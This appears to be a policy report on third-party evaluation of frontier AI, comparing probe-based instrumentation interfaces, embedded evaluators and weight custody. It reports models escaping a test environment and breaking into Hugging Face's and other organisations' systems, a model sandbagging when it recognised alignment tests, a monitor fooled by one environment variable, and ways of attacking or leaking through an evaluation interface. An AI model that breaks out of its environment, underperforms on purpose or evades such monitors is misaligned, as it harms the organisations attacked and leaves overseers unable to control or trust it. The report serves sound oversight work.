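| 1 in 10 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

Every row uses the same probe. The first row corresponds to a validation study with equal numbers of deceptive and honest examples, while the last might resemble monitoring of ordinary use. If one case in 10,000 is deceptive, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real.

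If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, requiring both tests to flag a conversation would leave 90 real alarms and 100 false ones, so 47% of the remaining alarms would be real. Two probes on the same activations are unlikely to make independent mistakes, though, because the same odd phrasing may affect both. A more promising second test is to have a person or an auditing model read the flagged conversations.

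An evaluator who receives only the number of alarms would also struggle to tell whether any conversations were deceptive. In the example, the probe flags 1.009% of conversations, compared with 1.000% if none were deceptive. To detect that difference, the evaluator would need to know the false-alarm rate very precisely. Measuring it on 10,000 honest conversations gives a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, ten times the rate of deception they are looking for.

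### Do results on reference models carry over?

Software tests on open models should carry over to a closed model better than probe tests do. If the code finds the right layer in several open models of similar design, it will probably do so in the closed model. A probe has to learn a new direction for each model, so its error rates on an open model are only a rough guide to its error rates on the closed one. Khatri warns that a probe's accuracy holds only for data like its test data, and that a new model version or a different prompt template can reduce it.

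Planted behaviours may also be easier to find than natural ones. Training on a narrow set of examples can leave strong traces in a model's activations, as happened with one of the secret-keeping models. A behaviour that emerged gradually over months of varied training might be less distinct, so detection rates are probably higher for planted behaviours than for natural ones. The false alarm rate could rise or fall in a larger model, which may represent deception more clearly but also discuss it more often in harmless contexts.

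The most relevant experiment would be to plant behaviours in copies of the closed model. The provider could fine-tune the copies inside an enclave, while an outside group chooses the behaviours and doesn't tell the testers which copies were altered. Developers already do something similar internally. Anthropic says it tested its arguments about alignment on models with planted flaws, though less extensively than it had intended.

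An evaluator can gather further evidence from the unaltered closed model by changing one condition that should affect the signal and keeping everything else the same. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports such a comparison from Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.5. When the model had a reason to underperform, 52% of its reasoning traces showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0% when it had no such reason. That result came from written reasoning, but an evaluator could run the same comparison with a probe. If the probe's scores did not change between the two conditions, the evaluator would have little reason to trust it as a detector of test awareness.

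OpenAI also recommends that reports state which claim a test supports and which system it covered, including the tools, safeguards and computing budget. Reports of results from an interface need the same details, because a probe validated on short chats may behave differently when the model works for hours with tools.

Even a successful validation can expire, since a model trained against a probe may stop being readable by it.

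### Does the leak stay within its limit?

A 25 MB cap limits an attacker to 1/5,600 of the example model's 140 GB, so a leakage test should concentrate on what the cap doesn't prevent, such as an attacker learning the architecture, recovering hidden prompts or getting help with building an imitation. It should also check whether anyone can get around the cap.

An independent team would attack a reference model through the interface with the same budget as a real evaluator. The reference model must contain information that isn't public, because the attackers could recognise an ordinary Llama model and download its weights. The organisers could train a new model, or they could alter an open one without disclosing how and give credit only for recovering the alterations. They could also hide random strings in the system prompt, since the attackers couldn't guess them.

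| Secret | Measure of success |
|---|---|
| Width, number of layers and number of experts | Correct answers, compared with guesses by people without access |
| Weights | Share recovered, and how closely the recovered part reproduces the original's calculations |
| System prompt | Number of hidden strings recovered |
| Abilities | Improvement in an imitation trained with the interface's signals, compared with one trained on the same text alone |

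Attackers may fail because they lack skill. The organisers should first switch off some of the protections and check whether the attackers can carry out a known attack, such as finding the model's width from full logits. If they can't, their later failure against the complete interface provides little assurance that it is secure.

The attackers should also be free to break the rules the designers rely on. They could combine results from several accounts, restart the enclave to reset the budget, send malformed requests to learn from the error messages, and measure how long each answer takes. A test that allowed only well-formed requests from one account would miss most of these attacks.

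The identity checks can also leak. If each request returned an eight-number fingerprint made with a new random table, 1,024 requests would give an evaluator enough equations to reconstruct one token's activation. The fingerprints should therefore stay inside the enclave, and only the verdict should leave. Song describes a less obvious leak that arises if rounding sometimes prevents an honest provider from producing a proof. These failures depend on hidden activations, so someone who observes enough of them can learn about the activations. Lim and Yong do not claim that their proofs hide the weights, so a closed provider could not simply publish the proofs.

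If one attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Providers could reduce this problem by publishing the reference interface and paying a reward for new attacks, as software companies do for security flaws. They would need to repeat the test whenever they added an operation to the menu, because an attacker might use the new signal to solve equations that the old signals left unsolved.

### A staged plan

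These tests can start with public models and move to a commercial model only after the interface has passed on the public ones. None of the work below tests the design in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which has not been implemented yet.

| Stage | Condition for moving on | What people have done |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare readings on small open models | Errors within tolerance, and deliberate mistakes detected | Done for individual tools (Khatri; *Confidence Without Cause*) |
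| 2. Run the whole interface on a large open model in an enclave | The same results as direct measurement | Partly: Pour Demain captured activations from GLM-5.1 but published only timings |
| 3. Search for planted behaviours through the interface | Detection and false-alarm rates good enough for the intended use | Partly: the auditing games gave testers more direct access |
| 4. Attack a secret reference model | Known attacks work without the protections and fail with them | Not reported in any of the four published enclave trials; researchers have attacked ordinary APIs |
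| 5. Offer a short menu of signals on a closed model | Identity confirmed, and results consistent with planted behaviours in copies | Partly: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran in an enclave, but the evaluators received no internal signals (Trask and colleagues) |
| 6. Keep checking after release | Customers get the tested version, and updates trigger new tests | Partly: prototypes from Anthropic and Schnabl and colleagues |

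The fourth stage should come before the fifth because a provider cannot take back leaked information. The third could run alongside the fourth because it uses different models and people. If evaluators could not detect planted behaviours after rounding and averaging, the designers would have to make the interface return more detailed signals and repeat the leakage test on those signals.

An interface would have to restart at the first stage after a software update, and a new model would require new probes and new error rates. Most of the early tests could run automatically. Finding skilled attackers and preparing hundreds of clean models would take longer, so it would make sense for providers to share a reference interface and divide the cost. They could complete the first four stages without putting any commercial model at risk.

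## When is an interface better than embedding evaluators or sharing weights?

Even an interface that passed all these tests would let evaluators study only the model. In March 2026 a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, METR found that changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read from the computer they run on, made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, which Anthropic would then have been much less likely to monitor. Evaluators could not have found this flaw by studying activations, because it was in the software around the model.

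METR's visit is an example of embedding, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems, documents and staff. Another alternative to an interface is custody, where the provider gives a copy of the weights to a body both sides trust, such as a government institute, to test on its own computers.

| | Instrumentation interface | Embedded evaluators | Custody of the weights |
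|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | The model's internals, as far as the menu allows | Models, training and company practice, as far as the agreement allows | Any analysis of the model, but nothing about the company |
| Independence | The provider runs the service and can refuse requests | The company approves people and access | The provider cannot block a test |
| Secrecy of the model | Software can cap what leaves | People remember what they see | A complete copy exists outside the company |
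| Secrecy of the tests | Good, if the analysis runs in an enclave | Poor on the company's own devices | Good |
| Repeatability | High: the same request works on each version | Low: results depend on people and access | High, even for models the provider has retired |
| Cost | High to build, low for each test | Months of skilled work each time | High: hardware, security and serving software |
| Unexpected leads | Slow if they need a new operation | Quick if staff may answer questions | Quick for the model, impossible for the company |

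### What each arrangement does best

Custody of the weights gives the deepest access to the model itself. The custodian can fine-tune the model, the most effective technique in the sandbagging and unlearning experiments, without depending on an interface to support it. The custodian can also rerun a test on a frozen copy years later, if a new question comes up about an old result after the provider has stopped offering the model.

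Sharing weights increases the risk of theft because each new custodian gives thieves another place to attack, and a provider cannot take back stolen weights. Custodians also need a lot of hardware. Just holding 3 terabytes of weights in memory would take 38 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Custodians would also need the provider's serving software, which may be as secret as the weights, and a new copy of the weights every time the provider updated the model.

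Embedding evaluators is better for finding problems that nobody has thought to look for. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026 investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The investigators asked staff how OpenAI had put together the datasets they were analysing, and requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first had gaps. An evaluator who receives a strange histogram from an interface can't ask such questions unless the provider appoints someone to answer them.

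*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* also argues that embedding evaluators can be more secure than giving them remote access. Remote evaluators need credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who stole them might be able to copy weights, remove safeguards or insert a backdoor. A company can require on-site evaluators to use its own devices and work in secure rooms. European Central Bank inspectors, for example, work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and have read-only access to its systems.

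This argument is strong against a remote service that offers nearly everything, but weaker against one that offers only a few operations. With a 25 MB cap, stolen credentials cannot yield a copy of the example model. Embedding can also leak information, because evaluators may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their work, and no byte cap limits what they remember. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests keeping them physically apart from unrelated operations and barring them from joining a competitor for some time afterwards. Some senior US bank examiners face a one-year restriction of this kind.

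An interface is better when many evaluators want to run the same test many times. Once both sides have validated a probe, running it again takes little more than computing time, although each new model needs its own probe. An embedded team has to redo much of its work at each company. An interface therefore suits a regulator that wants the same measurement from every release, but makes little sense for investigating a single incident.

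### The turn to embedding in September 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face changed the debate about outside evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that it happened during internal testing, before release, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

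In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Evaluators soon tried to define what such promises should mean. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September that has more than 100 signatories, calls for several evaluation organisations at each company, with the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments. Under its conditions, evaluators would keep editorial control, speak directly to the board, be protected from retaliation and have no other significant commercial business with the company. The letter allows only time-limited redactions that protect critical interests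 such as intellectual property, privacy and security.

OpenAI published its own terms four days later. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for outside assessors and seven principles for their work, one of which gives it time to fix problems before assessors publish them.

### OpenAI's agreements of 16 November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a non-profit research lab.

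| Organisation | What it will study | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment | Its own interpretability platform, operated by researchers who work inside OpenAI |
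| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their raw chain of thought, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |

The pilots differ in size and scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run, and has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors as well.

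Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the staff and pays for computing, but does not pay Transluce. Transluce may request more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse, and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". These grounds for redaction are broader than the AI Evaluator Forum's list, since almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Transluce can say if the redactions meaningfully affect the conclusions. The unredacted version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

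Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one such model. The main argument for embedding is that it can reveal risks from internal use, so this rule keeps the public from seeing some of the findings that an interface would be least able to provide.

Apollo's terms are somewhat different. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask for confidential information to be removed, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

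Goodfire's assignment is the most relevant to instrumentation interfaces because it centres on what happens inside the models, and it also looks the least like an independent evaluation. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'* reports that OpenAI had considered buying the company, and Mowshowitz compares the arrangement to contract work. An interface could also give measurements of internals to METR, Transluce and Apollo, which write for the public.

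Transluce acknowledges that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale objects that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

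EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (4 December 2026) reports that Nightingale researchers think OpenAI's limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

### Objections to interfaces

The most obvious weakness of an interface is that evaluators can run only the analyses that somebody foresaw. Designers can add operations to the menu or provide a programmable graph that lets evaluators build new ones from approved parts. However, reviewing each new operation takes time, and new operations help only when evaluators are following a lead about the model's computations, not one about a training dataset or a faulty monitor.

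The provider also controls the menu of measurements, so it could leave out the one most likely to embarrass it. It might do so in good faith, since the signals most informative to evaluators often disclose the most about the model. One remedy is to let an outside body write the menu and allow the provider to refuse an item only for a stated security reason. Another is to publish refusals, as Transluce plans to do. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly recommends that on-site evaluators get any information they ask for unless the company has a specific reason to deny it, which it should tell them.

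Embedding alone does not solve this problem. OpenAI decides what Transluce may see, just as it would decide what an interface returned. However, a person on site is more likely to notice that something is missing.

An interface can reveal some information about training and internal use, because a provider could connect it to checkpoints saved during training and to models that only its employees use. If the example model's provider saved 20 checkpoints, an evaluator could request the same deception histogram for each and see when a group of high scores appeared, though the probe would need retraining as the model changed.

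The second half of the objection is harder to answer. Apollo argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. Through an interface, an evaluator could learn that an internal model can tell when it is being tested, but not which permissions the company gives it, whether anyone reads the alerts it triggers, or what happens afterwards. The company could build a copy of its internal environment for remote testing, but *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that outsiders would struggle to verify the copy and that it would need constant updates, which might make it more work for the company than hosting evaluators.

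The last objection, a political one, is that a provider could offer five harmless measurements, call this "white-box access" and use it as a reason to refuse anything more. No technical design prevents that. The AI Evaluator Forum says that embedding should complement wider access rather than replace it, and the same condition makes sense for interfaces. OpenAI's offer of "employee-like access" became considerably narrower between September and the November agreements, which suggests that any arrangement carries this risk. An agreement would be harder to weaken if it listed the claims evaluators must be able to check instead of only naming a type of access.

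### Objections to embedding

Embedded evaluators depend on the company, which approves them, lends them devices, chooses which systems they can enter and decides whether to invite them back. Even evaluators who take no payment therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with it. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

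Working on the company's devices also makes it difficult to keep tests secret. This matters little when the evaluator is reading old transcripts, but if the evaluator brings private prompts, the company could later train on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* argues that evaluators need protection too because of this danger.

Publication is a weak point of embedding evaluators because the public has to take redacted findings partly on trust. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* mentions exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before evaluators publish. Such a clause would make volunteering less risky for the company, but the worst findings would be the most likely to go unpublished. An interface can reduce this problem by automatically signing and releasing results under rules both sides agreed to beforehand.

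Companies also have reasons to hesitate about embedding evaluators. Evaluators' records can end up in court; a US judge ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. If embedding remains voluntary, only companies that accept evaluators take on this risk. Few organisations have the skills to do the work, so a programme covering every large developer would compete for the people who now test models before release.

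### What the law requires

EU law comes closest to requiring something like an instrumentation interface. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check the provider's compliance when the information it has requested is insufficient. It may ask for access through "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, and set a deadline. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026.

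The phrase "technical means and tools" seems broad enough to cover probe scores or activations, but Article 92 does not name them and leaves the detailed arrangements to implementing rules. With a tested interface, the Commission could ask for something specific, and a provider would find it harder to argue that internals cannot be measured safely. The power belongs to the Commission, though, and gives academics and independent auditors no right of access themselves.

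The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code's standard of "appropriate" access is so vague that a provider and an evaluator could interpret it quite differently.

Illinois's SB 315 focuses on the company's conduct. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of safeguards. They must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with these requirements. An auditor could check much of this through documents and interviews, so the audit is closer to embedding than to an interface. But if a developer promised in its framework that a particular probe would monitor every internal model, the auditor would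 need some way to test the probe.

California's SB 53 covers internal use more directly. Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Embedded evaluators could check those assessments.

### Using the arrangements together

The arrangements work best together when one produces a lead that another can follow. Suppose an outside evaluator sees high deception scores on 26 of 1,000 answers, as in the sample response, but may not read the transcripts. An embedded colleague could read those 26 answers and look for similar passages in the training data, which an interface does not normally provide.

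Embedded evaluators' findings can also lead to additions to the interface. If Apollo's team found that a model's reasoning omitted its plans to evade a monitor, the team could help build a probe for such plans. After a review, the provider could add the probe to the interface's menu. Other groups could then run it on later versions of the model without spending four months on site, and could use their own measurements to dispute Apollo's interpretation.

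Embedded evaluators could also use the interface. If its terminal were in a secure room at the company, they could examine raw activations that are too large or too revealing to send out, and take away only their findings. They would not need credentials that work over the internet. They could also check claims that remote users have to take on trust, such as whether the checkpoint behind the interface is the one employees use.

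Custody makes the most sense when it covers only a few models and the custodian has strong security, especially if the evaluator has reason to distrust the provider or expects to need the model long after its release. The custodian does not have to give every evaluator the weights. It could keep them in an enclave and run the interface itself, using a menu that the provider helped write but could not change alone. A second copy of the weights would still be a risk for the provider, but the provider could no longer withdraw an evaluator's access after an unwelcome result.
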